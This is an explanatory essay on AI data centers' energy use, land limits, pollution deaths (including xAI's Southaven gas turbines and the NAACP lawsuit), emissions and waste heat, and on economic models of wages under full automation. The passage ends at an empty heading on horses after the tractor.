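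Data centers' electricity use is growing by roughly 15 percent a year, but because they use only 1.7 percent of the world's electricity, a year of that growth adds a quarter of 1 percent to the total. If all other use grows by 2 percent, the total grows by 2.2 percent. Total growth would approach 15 percent only after data centers used most of the world's electricity, and at these rates they would not use even half of it until about 2059.

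The table shows how long it would take for solar farms to need 5 percent of arable land, and all of it, if they supplied all electricity and were built only on arable land. Five percent is similar to the share that ethanol took from staple crops. This scenario is far more pessimistic than any real plan.

| Growth in electricity use | Years until 5% of arable land | Years until all arable land |
|---|---|---|
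| Everything at 2% | 39 | 190 |
| Data centers at 15% for 10 years, then 2%; the rest at 2% | 37 | 188 |
| Data centers at 15% for 30 years, then 2%; the rest at 2% | 25 | 166 |
| Data centers at 15% throughout; the rest at 2% | 25 | 56 |
| Everything at 15% | 5 | 27 |

Another decade of rapid growth in data centers hardly changes the dates, but growth that never slows brings the last date forward by more than a century. The 5 percent column also shows that food could become expensive decades before panels covered every field.

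The estimate of 10 watts per square meter is reasonable; Masley's figures for US solar farms imply 10 to 13. Panels that produced twice as much would delay the dates by 35 years at 2 percent growth, but by only 5 years at 15 percent. Counting only electricity is a bigger simplification. World energy use of all kinds averages about 20 TW, and 140 TW is seven times that. If solar power also had to replace the fuel in cars, furnaces and factories, the land would run out sooner, though the switch would take less than the full 20 TW because electric motors waste less energy than engines.

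### A model in which growth never slows

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, ask when growing energy demand would exhaust everything the Earth can supply. They give the time to reach a limit as t = k / r, where r is the growth rate. For a limit on yearly supply, k is the natural logarithm of that limit divided by present use. The world uses 633 exajoules (EJ) a year, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 5.5 million EJ, or 8,600 times as much, so k is about 9.1. Demand would equal all of that sunlight in about 450 years at 2 percent growth, or 60 years at 15 percent.

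Fusion would do little to change these limits. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, to meet present energy demand for 25 billion years, but the supply would last less than 150 years if demand grew by 15 percent a year.

These formulas apply 15 percent growth to all of the world's energy use, although data centers account for only about 0.2 percent of it. Starting from the data centers' own 1.5 EJ would delay the solar limit by about 40 years. Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation applies 15 percent annual growth only to AI's energy use and 2 percent to all other use. It uses system dynamics, a method that tracks how stocks such as fuel reserves and power plants grow and shrink over time. Coal, oil, gas and uranium run out, and fusion and solar power replace them. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium used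 as fusion fuel runs out in 2200. At those growth rates, the world would use more than 200 times as much energy in 2100 as it does now.

The simulation leaves out farming, population and climate, so it can cover the planet with solar panels without accounting for the lost food production. It also treats all data centers as AI. Its main weakness is that the growth rates are fixed. Nachtrieb and Smith discuss several things that could slow AI's growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data, but the simulation keeps the rate at 15 percent. That rate matches the past five years and is close to the IEA's projection to 2030, but there is no comparable evidence for the 70 years after that.

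Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit if industry had to expand into space, as the paper concludes it must. The arithmetic is still sound. Even an enormous energy supply delays a shortage only briefly if demand keeps doubling every five years, which weakens the usual reassurance that the Earth has plenty of energy.

### Deserts, nuclear power and efficiency

Solar farms can be built in deserts instead of on cropland. Covering the Sahara's roughly 9 million square kilometers with them could supply about 90 TW, 28 times the world's present electricity use. If data centers' electricity use grew by 15 percent a year for only another decade, and all electricity use grew by 2 percent a year after that, the Sahara would be enough for about 165 years. But if all electricity use grew by 15 percent a year, solar farms would fill the Sahara in 24 years and all of the world's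 arable land less than 7 years later. Deserts can therefore solve the land problem only if growth slows. Desert solar farms also require either long power lines or data centers in the desert itself, where cooling water is scarce.

Nuclear plants need about an acre per megawatt, by Masley's estimate. Plants producing 140 TW would take up an area equal to 4 percent of the world's arable land, so competition with food production would be modest even at that scale. Today's reactors would soon run short of fuel, however, because known uranium resources hold about 5,600 EJ by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, little more than one year's supply at 140 TW. Reactors that breed new fuel would make the uranium last many times longer, and fusion would remove the fuel limit for as long as growth stayed moderate. In 2022, a US laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered for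 the first time, but companies are still working toward a commercial plant. All the energy from fission or fusion plants would also end up as heat on Earth.

More efficient chips help less than they seem to. Data centers' electricity use has grown by about 15 percent a year while chips were improving, so that rate already includes past efficiency gains. A further one-time halving of the energy per computation would delay the dates by five years if growth then continued at 15 percent. Efficiency also lets a company earn more from each kilowatt-hour, and so pay more for power. It relieves the pressure on other users only if demand for computing grows more slowly than efficiency improves.

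### Data centers in orbit

Sunlight is stronger in space than on the ground, and in some orbits it is almost never interrupted. A data center that draws 1 GW would need about 100 square kilometers of solar farm on Earth, but about 3 square kilometers of solar panels in orbit if they turned 25 percent of the light into electricity. Cooling would take more area, although companies advertise the cold of space as free cooling. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the data center would have to radiate all of its heat, which at 60°C takes another 0.7 square kilometers of two-sided radiator panels.

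Orbital data centers were still being planned when Nachtrieb and Smith wrote in April 2026. SpaceX had asked US regulators for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centers, and LoneStar Data Holdings was pursuing a similar idea.

The amount of equipment that would have to be launched is a large obstacle to moving data centers into orbit. Suppose an orbital data center weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, including panels, radiators and servers, and a rocket carries 100 tonnes. Moving all of today's data centers would take about 5,500 launches. Launching only the capacity added by 15 percent annual growth would take more than 800 in the first year. Orbital data centers are therefore unlikely to ease the pressure on grids such as PJM's in the next few years, when the shortage of power plants is most acute.

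In the long run, space offers far more room for energy growth, but not enough for it to continue forever. The Sun's total output is about 2 billion times what reaches the Earth, yet using all of it would allow only about another 140 years of growth at 15 percent a year. The location of the machines matters more to people on Earth. A data center in orbit needs no farmland or river water, but if a solar collector in orbit beams its power down, the machines it supplies still compete for land and cooling here.

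The option of building in orbit could also limit what companies will pay for land. At $200 per kilogram, launching the 1 GW data center would cost $2 billion. If all other costs were equal, a company choosing between that and a solar farm on 100 square kilometers (about 25,000 acres) could pay up to roughly $80,000 an acre before orbit became cheaper. Most farmland sells for a small fraction of that, so farmers could lose their land to solar farms long before land became expensive enough to push companies into orbit.

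## Clean air and a stable climate, which no one has to bid for

A company that wants a farmer's land has to offer a price the farmer will accept, but it can often release exhaust over the same farm without paying anything. People can therefore lose clean air no matter how rich they are.

Economists call this kind of harm an external cost, one that a buyer or seller causes but other people bear. Suppose a gas turbine produces a kWh for 8 cents and causes 2 cents' worth of illness. Its owner will sell to anyone who pays more than 8 cents, although the full cost is 10. A filter that prevented the illness for 1 cent per kWh would benefit society, but the owner would lose money on it. A 2-cent tax on the pollution would make the filter worth buying.

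Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that generating electricity for US data centers caused $24.6 billion of external costs in 2025, with $20 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from air pollution. That is about 10 cents per kWh, compared with an average commercial price of 13.4 cents. The greenhouse gas estimate depends heavily on the assumed damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Muller assumes $190. With an older government figure of $50, the total falls to $9.9 billion. Both totals include cryptocurrency mining, which used about a fifth of the electricity.

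Even a charge of 10 cents per kWh would probably not stop many AI companies. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) cites an estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which is at least $1.14 per kWh. The charge would take less than a tenth of that revenue, though a larger share of the profit. It would protect people mainly by giving companies a reason to buy cleaner power, since few communities could outbid them for the right to pollute.

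### From exhaust to illness

Power plants that burn coal or gas release nitrogen oxides, and coal plants also release sulfur dioxide. Masley explains in *A crash course on US air pollution* that both react in the air to form fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they are at most 2.5 micrometers wide. Some of these particles pass through the lungs into the blood, and about half of the deaths from PM2.5 are due to diseases of the heart and blood vessels. The particles can stay in the air for up to a week and harm people hundreds of miles away. Outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, roughly 70,000 of them through PM2.5.

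To estimate the deaths from a power plant, researchers calculate its emissions, model how these spread and react, and convert the rise in PM2.5 into deaths. The last step uses a formula:

extra deaths = D × (1 − e^(−βx))

D is the number of people in an area who die each year from all causes, x is the rise in PM2.5 in micrograms per cubic meter, and β measures how strongly death rates respond to that rise. Estimates of β come from long-term studies of large groups of people. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses values from 0.0064 to 0.0113. In a city where 10,000 people die each year, a rise of 0.1 micrograms per cubic meter would cause 6 to 11 more deaths a year.

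The formula has no safe threshold, so even a rise of 0.01 micrograms per cubic meter across the United States, where about 3 million people die each year, works out to 190 to 340 extra deaths. That is too few to detect in death records. National estimates for data centers add up many tiny risks like these, so their accuracy depends on the models used to calculate them.

### How many people die from data centers' pollution

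The best-known estimate comes from *The Unpaid Toll*, a December 2024 paper. UC Riverside (2024) announced the paper's central result as 1,300 deaths a year by 2030, with a range of 940 to 1,590. The researchers have since revised the paper and renamed it *Health-Informed Computing*.

In the new version, Han, Wu and colleagues divide the US grid into 14 regions. If data centers use 5 percent of a region's electricity, the researchers assign them 5 percent of its power plants' emissions. They add pollution from backup diesel generators, which they assume emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, and enter the total into a health model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Muller uses records for about 2,800 individual data centers and a different health model.

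| Estimate | Year | Electricity | Deaths | Health cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Wu and colleagues | 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| Muller | 2025 | 251 TWh | about 460 | $4.6 billion |
| Han, Wu and colleagues, low growth | 2028 | 325 TWh | 705 | $11.7 billion |
| Han, Wu and colleagues, high growth | 2028 | 580 TWh | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

The 460 deaths in the table are Muller's total cost divided by roughly $10 million per death. Per kWh, Han, Wu and colleagues find about a third more deaths than Muller but twice the cost, mainly because their figures imply a higher cost per death. The similar death estimates are encouraging, but both studies could share an error because both assign data centers an average share of existing pollution. If new demand instead keeps old coal plants open, the pollution it adds could be much worse than average.

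The deaths for 2023 are about 0.5 percent of all US deaths from outdoor air pollution, and the high estimate for 2028 is about 1.5 percent. If AI uses 15 to 25 percent of data centers' electricity, as EPRI estimates, it accounted for roughly 65 to 115 of the 2023 deaths. Han, Wu and colleagues call the national impact modest, and Masley expects data centers to be more of a local air problem than a national one.

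The people most harmed by data centers' air pollution can live far from the data centers. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* counts about 4 million people living within a mile of 550 US data centers with environmental permits. But most of the pollution comes from power plants elsewhere on the grid. Some of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, whose coal plants help supply Virginia's data centers. Households in the most affected county bear about seven times the average health cost.

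Companies could prevent some of this harm cheaply by moving computing to places with cleaner power. Han, Wu and colleagues simulated this for one technology company with 13 US data center locations, assuming that each could use up to 1.5 times its usual electricity. The best schedule for health cut the estimated health cost by 26 percent and electricity costs by 2 percent. A company that pays only for electricity would choose a different schedule, which cut electricity costs by 5 percent but raised the health cost by 6 percent.

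### xAI's gas turbines near Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid could not supply the site as soon as xAI wanted, so the company installed gas turbines on trailers across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports that regulators counted 69 of them by July 2026, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. Their capacity was about 1,775 MW.

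Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the level over similar land 10 to 20 km away. They compared this difference with its value at the same hour and date in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, the nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the country. The increase in August and September was more than twice as large.

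xAI's turbines very likely caused the increase in pollution. The pollution grew as xAI added turbines without nitrogen oxide controls, and it spread downwind and built up when the wind was weak. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase. Construction at the site before the turbines arrived had no detectable effect.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. About 76 percent are Black, and 27 percent live below the poverty line. Two thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorized the turbines. The nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 km away. Gaffney interviewed a family in Southaven who don't believe they could afford to move, and whose children say the turbines' noise keeps them awake.

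The health estimate is less certain than the satellite measurements because it relies on calculated emissions and a model of how they spread. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, at a cost of $49 million. More than 80 percent of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, and half occur more than about 150 km from the site. Using a newer study of how PM2.5 affects death rates would nearly double the total. The estimate leaves out ozone, childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide, and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

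Other on-site gas plants, the option that kept household bills lower in the Texas model, may do similar harm. Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers* estimates 3.4 to 6.5 deaths a year from a data center with gas turbines in Loudoun County, Virginia.

Using the grid instead of the Southaven turbines would have spared southern Memphis most of the extra nitrogen dioxide, but it might not have saved lives in total. In Qiang and colleagues' main model, the turbines do about as much harm per kWh as the regional grid, which still burns some coal, when sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are counted as well as nitrogen oxides.

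xAI could have avoided most of the harm with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that turns nitrogen oxides in exhaust into nitrogen and water. Turbines without SCR produced 78 percent of the site's electricity but 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. Adding SCR to them would prevent about 88 percent of the deaths. Whether the equipment seems worth its cost depends on which harm a regulator counts, and for how long:

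| Harm counted | Period | Harm prevented per dollar spent on SCR for a new turbine |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 1 year | $0.18 |
| All states | 2 years | $0.33–0.34 |
| All states | 30 years | $1.49–1.62 |
| Mississippi only | 30 years | $0.27–0.29 |

A turbine can run for decades, but Mississippi's rule for mobile equipment lets it stay at one site for less than a year. If each state considers only the months a turbine spends there, or only its own residents, no state has a reason to require equipment that benefits the whole country.

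xAI has run the turbines without air permits. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, explains that Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that it didn't need them, because the turbines were on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines named in the suit as one violation a day, a year of penalties could reach $1.2 billion, about 25 times the estimated health cost.

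The US Justice Department took xAI's side and argued that shutting off the power would threaten national security. Jones (2026) reports in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* that on October 19 Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's attempt to end the case. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP. On October 30 Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources, but she did not decide whether xAI broke the law.

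Mississippi has set dates for removing the turbines, and the cleanest will go first. Permission for the units with SCR expires at the end of 2026, while most of the others can stay until some time between March and July 2027. xAI is building a permanent gas plant of about 1,240 MW at the same site, and its permit requires SCR. The 2025 permit for 15 turbines at the company's first Memphis data center also requires it, so AI data centers can run on gas with SCR.

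### Data centers' share of greenhouse gas emissions

Data centers cause about half a percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy, which total roughly 38 billion tonnes a year. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA put the emissions from their electricity at 180 million tonnes. A rough check gives a similar result. Syed and colleagues cite average emissions of 318 grams per kWh in high-income countries and 457 grams in developing countries with their own AI programs. At those rates, the 485 TWh that data centers used in 2025 would have produced 154 to 222 million tonnes.

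The true figure may be somewhat higher if data centers cluster on dirtier grids. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) attributes 45 million tonnes of emissions to 82 TWh of electricity use, or about 540 grams per kWh. If all data centers in the world emitted that much per kWh, their share would be 0.7 percent.

Some publications give much larger shares. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* repeats an estimate that data centers cause 2.5 to 3.7 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions, which would be 1.3 to 2 billion tonnes. Data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024, so each kWh would have had to cause at least 3 kilograms of emissions. A coal plant emits about 1 kilogram per kWh, so electricity use alone can't explain the estimate.

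The IEA expects data centers' emissions to grow 70 percent by 2030, which would bring their share of emissions to between 0.8 and 1 percent. On-site gas plants could push it higher. Qiang and colleagues cite a count of 189 GW of gas plants in development to power US data centers directly, nearly twice as much as six months earlier. If developers built all of them and ran them at 60 percent of capacity, the plants would emit about 450 million tonnes a year, more than twice what data centers cause now. Developers will probably cancel many of these projects.

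Data centers are a small cause of climate change today, but fast growth on fossil fuels could make them a major one within decades. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted adds about 0.45°C of warming. Emitting 350 million tonnes a year for 30 years would add about 0.005°C. If data centers' electricity use instead grew by 15 percent a year for 30 years, and gas plants supplied all of it, those plants would by then emit about 13 billion tonnes a year, a third of today's world total.

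### Whether AI could cut more emissions than it causes

AI could reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by finding methane leaks, managing power grids and running buildings with less energy. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA calculated that widespread use of existing AI tools could cut energy emissions by about 5 percent in 2035, or 1.4 billion tonnes, which is several times what it expects data centers to emit. This estimate comes from a scenario that assumes wide adoption. The IEA warned that nothing yet ensured such adoption and that the actual effect could be marginal.

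AI tools could offset data centers' current emissions by cutting other emissions by about 0.5 percent. That seems achievable, but AI can also raise emissions elsewhere. If it made the world economy 1 percent larger without changing emissions per dollar, it would add about 380 million tonnes of emissions a year, roughly twice what data centers now emit.

Muller estimates that if AI raised US output by 0.5 percent, the damage from its electricity use would equal 2.4 percent of that gain. The winners could then easily compensate everyone harmed, but nothing requires them to, and a family downwind of a turbine may receive none of the extra output.

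### When waste heat would warm the planet

For now, the carbon dioxide from a gas plant matters far more to the climate than its heat. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which adds about 0.04 watts per square meter across the Earth's surface. Data centers contribute about 0.0001 watts per square meter. The IPCC put the effect of long-lived greenhouse gases at 3.3 watts per square meter in 2019, more than 80 times as much as all waste heat. The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometers, so adding 1 watt per square meter through waste heat would take 510 TW, about 25 times present energy use.

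Growth could eventually reverse this. Energy use would reach 510 TW in about 165 years at 2 percent growth a year, or 23 years at 15 percent. Data centers alone use much less energy now, but at 15 percent growth they would reach 510 TW in about 65 years. If fusion supplied all the energy the world uses in 2100 in Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, waste heat would reach about 8 watts per square meter, more than twice the current effect of greenhouse gases.

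In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam calculated that waste heat could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use kept growing by around 1 percent a year. That growth would multiply energy use by about 21,000 over 1,000 years. At 15 percent a year, the same increase would take about 70 years.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than fusion does, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But the amount of sunlight limits how much power they can supply, and collectors in orbit that beamed power down would add heat as fusion does. Waste heat is therefore a limit for an industry that never stops growing on Earth, but it is no reason to worry about the data centers now under construction.

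### Whether industry could use up the oxygen

In some extreme scenarios, including one by Andrew Critch, oxygen is among the things that automated industry might use up. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Burning fossil fuels removes roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, or one part in 30,000. At that rate, the oxygen in each breath would take about 5,000 years to fall by 17 percent, the difference between sea level and Denver, Colorado.

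The fuel would run out long before then. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves would release about 3,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and use only 0.3 percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Faster growth would exhaust the fuel sooner but would not increase the total oxygen used. Rusting machines would not change the result much either, because their iron comes mostly from ores that already contained oxygen, which smelting removes.

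EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* claims that the oxygen in the atmosphere would last hundreds of thousands of years even if plants and plankton stopped producing it. The article gives no calculation, but the claim is believable. Burning or decay of all the carbon in living things and soils would use up less than 1 percent of the oxygen, and after that only slow reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would remove more.

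An industry could deliberately remove oxygen from the atmosphere, for instance to stop corrosion. Separating a tonne of oxygen from air takes about 250 kWh with today's industrial equipment, so removing all of it would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 1,700 years. An industry hundreds of times larger than today's could do this in principle, but it would also produce dangerous amounts of waste heat.

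Pollution can make air harmful even though all the world's engines and power plants together barely change its oxygen level. Oxygen makes up about 21 percent of dry air, whereas the US one-hour limit for nitrogen dioxide is 100 parts per billion, or one ten-millionth of the air. A few dozen turbines can noticeably raise the nitrogen dioxide level over a city.

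## Human wages when land and energy are fixed

Most people pay for food, housing and heat with wages. Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, partly because each new machine could do only some tasks and people were still needed for the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human workers at every task, including physical work, would leave no task that only people could do.

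### More workers on the same land

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argues that AGI could push pay below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. The argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land or energy in fixed supply, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling L, K and W doubles output. With AGI, L includes AI workers as well as people.

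In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker adds to output. That is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

Suppose L and K both grow n-fold while A and W stay the same. The wage is then multiplied by n^(a−1) × n^b = n^(a+b−1), which equals n^(−c) because a + b = 1 − c. If c is positive, the wage falls as n grows, because each worker has less land and energy to work with and so adds less to output. If c were zero, the wage would stay the same however many machines companies built.

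| After L and K grow 1,000-fold | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, compared with before | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Total output | 501 | 126 |
| Rent for a hectare of land | 501 | 126 |
| Land that a day's wage can rent | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Technology level that would keep the wage steady | 2.0 | 7.9 |

Unless technology improves, the wage halves when c is 0.1 and falls to about an eighth of its starting level when c is 0.3. If the thousandfold increase took 50 years (about 15 percent a year), technology would have to improve by 1.4 percent a year in the first case and 4.2 percent a year in the second to keep the wage steady.

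Better technology doesn't make land more affordable, because in this formula it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. It can make food more affordable, because land is only part of the cost of growing it. If land accounts for 30 percent of that cost, a day's wage would buy only an eighth as much food, even in an economy where c is 0.1. Farming methods would have to become eight times as productive to make up for this.

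The exponent c equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of the fixed resource. Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that natural resources receive a relatively small share today, so this downward pressure on wages appears weak for now. One simulation in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses a share of 10 percent. But the formula assumes the share never changes. If companies found it hard to do without land or energy, the share would grow as these became scarce, and wages would fall faster.

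In the short run, factories and roads could be the scarce resource instead. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking. If a were 0.6 and the number of workers grew tenfold before companies could add any capital, the wage would fall to 40 percent of its old level. But AGI could also speed up construction and invention, so wages might rise for years before they fell.

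### Why hunger would no longer stop the fall

For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly, so population growth pushed wages down to subsistence. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because when workers starved, the survivors had more land each and wages recovered.

Machines that can do any job would prevent this recovery. If people starved or stopped working, the machines would keep working and their owners could build more of them, so labor would not become scarce. Barnett argues that the lowest possible wage would then depend on the energy a machine needs instead of the food a person needs. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, but people get tired and need sleep. A machine that used the same power and worked without rest would produce more per unit of energy.

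Korinek and Suh also include the cost of the machine. In their model, investors add machines until the return covers only wear and the minimum profit they will accept, and a person who does the same work earns the same amount. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs $100,000, loses 15 percent of its value each year and must earn a 5 percent profit. Leaving energy aside, the wage settles at $20,000 a year. If the machine's price falls to $10,000, the wage falls to $2,000.

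A one-time improvement in technology does not raise this final wage. It makes machines more profitable at first, so investors build more of them until the return falls back to its minimum. The owners of the fixed resource keep the gain. In the simulation with a 10 percent share, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks always remain for people.

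The same paper also has a more hopeful model, without fixed resources, in which machines automate research as well and wages rise without limit. Korinek and Suh think that both effects are plausible and that the effect of fixed resources will probably dominate eventually, but they did not model the two together.

### Barnett's odds

Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. The 2045 estimate is lower partly because new technology may keep raising the value of human work for a while. Laws might also protect human jobs, some customers may prefer to deal with people, and companies may not trust AI with management decisions at first.

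Over a longer period, Barnett expects innovation to slow while land and energy stay scarce. Technology can't improve forever, because even 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't follow that progress will end by 2125. The odds are a personal judgment, since the formula doesn't set a date. The date depends heavily on how fast the number of machines grows, because the same land lasts far longer at 2 percent annual growth than at 15 percent.

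### When full automation would raise wages

Trammell shows that when resources are fixed, wages reliably fall only if machines are also close to perfect substitutes for people. The table applies three of his formulas to an economy with one unit of human labor and a growing number of machines (K).

| Formula for output | Situation | Wage at K = 1 | Wage at K = 100 | Wage at K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
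| (√K + √L)² | Machines can work alone but also make people more productive | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| K + L | Machines replace people perfectly, and no resource is fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √(K + L) | Machines replace people perfectly, and a resource is fixed | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In all three cases, machines can produce everything without people, and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. But the wage rises fiftyfold in one case and falls by almost 99 percent in another. The table does not include the case where a resource is fixed but machines still make people somewhat more productive. Wages could rise or fall in that case, which may be the most realistic one for the first decades.

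Barnett replied that these are almost exactly the conditions in his own article. The two mainly disagree about how likely the conditions are to hold. Trammell accepts that natural resources matter little at today's scale, while Barnett's long-run argument is about a much larger economy.

### A worker's wage as the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, comes to a milder conclusion with a model that has no fixed resources. Computers can do every kind of work, and computing capacity keeps growing. Eventually computers take part in all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. An employer who hires a person then saves the computing that would have done the same job, and competition sets pay accordingly:

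wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

The wage is high if computing is scarce or automating the job takes a lot of it, and low if computing is plentiful and the job is easy to automate. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. If a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second rented for a hypothetical $2 an hour, replacing a brain would cost $20 to $2,000 an hour. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to between 20 cents and $20 an hour.

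Few jobs use everything a brain can do, so the computing that replaces a bookkeeper may cost far less than these figures. Physical work may pay better. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks need enough computing, people could go on doing them for a long time and keep a share of national income.

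The same paper puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22 operations per second, the equivalent of 10,000 to a million human brains. If AGI needed as much computing as a brain does, that capacity would be far too small to replace billions of workers, and the workers it could replace would still earn good wages. As capacity grows, the value of each unit falls, but in Restrepo's model it levels off above zero. Wages therefore level off too, while the economy keeps growing and labor's share of income approaches zero.

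Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they could earn their old wages there, so competition ensures that the average wage outside the zone is at least as high.

But the zone would need farmland, and its residents would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if land or another resource is limited, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of such resources. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain that workers would benefit. They point out that the proof compares full automation with no automation, so it does not show that workers would be better off than they are now.

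The price of land could matter far more than the price of computing. The world has about 1,700 square meters of arable land per person. Solar panels on that much land would supply about 17 kilowatts on average, or 400 kWh a day. If a machine that draws 1 kilowatt can do a person's job, and energy is its only significant cost, eight hours of human work would be worth 8 kWh, about a fiftieth of what the land could produce that day.

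At that price, a person with no other income could not rent enough land to grow their food, even if expensive electricity made wages high in dollars. But intensive farming could feed a person on less land, and expensive machines would raise the wage. The landowner can also choose solar power over farming only if someone will pay for more solar power on that site, and companies could fill deserts with panels first. The example assumes enormous growth in energy demand, far beyond what a few more data centers would add.

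### What comparative advantage can and cannot do

Many economists reply that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. The economist Noah Smith argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, a 2026 repost of an older essay). His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each producer does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

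Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour if used to see a patient, or $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 by seeing the patient. It still makes sense for the human to do it, because using AI for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it. People that rich might pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment or $300 for a haircut.

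This is a good answer to the claim that AI would leave people with nothing useful to do, but its prediction of high pay is weaker. Computing always has some other use, but the value of that use does not have to keep rising, and in Restrepo's model it falls until it levels off. The doctor who produces $200 an hour also can't earn more than that, which is a comfortable income at today's prices but not if a day's food costs $2,000.

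Smith concedes that the argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing chips are such a limit because human brains don't use them, but people do need energy and land. AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food. Smith therefore wants laws that keep data centers from taking too much energy or land. He compares the danger to what happened in India in the late 1800s, when growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

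Smith still thinks chips may remain the tighter limit, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. This is weak evidence because each new generation of factories has also made computing cheaper. The cost of a factory is therefore a poor guide to how much computing the world can afford.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show how a worker can have a comparative advantage and still not earn a living. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing because it gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, and the tractor gives up 10.

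A farmer who owns a horse and a tractor would let the horse plow an acre a day, freeing the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling paid a hypothetical 3 cents per ton-mile, the horse would bring in 30 cents a day. If its upkeep cost 40 cents a day, the farmer would do better to get rid of it, even though its comparative advantage would be unchanged. The horse, like a worker in Restrepo's model, is worth only the machine time it saves.

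### Horses after the tractor

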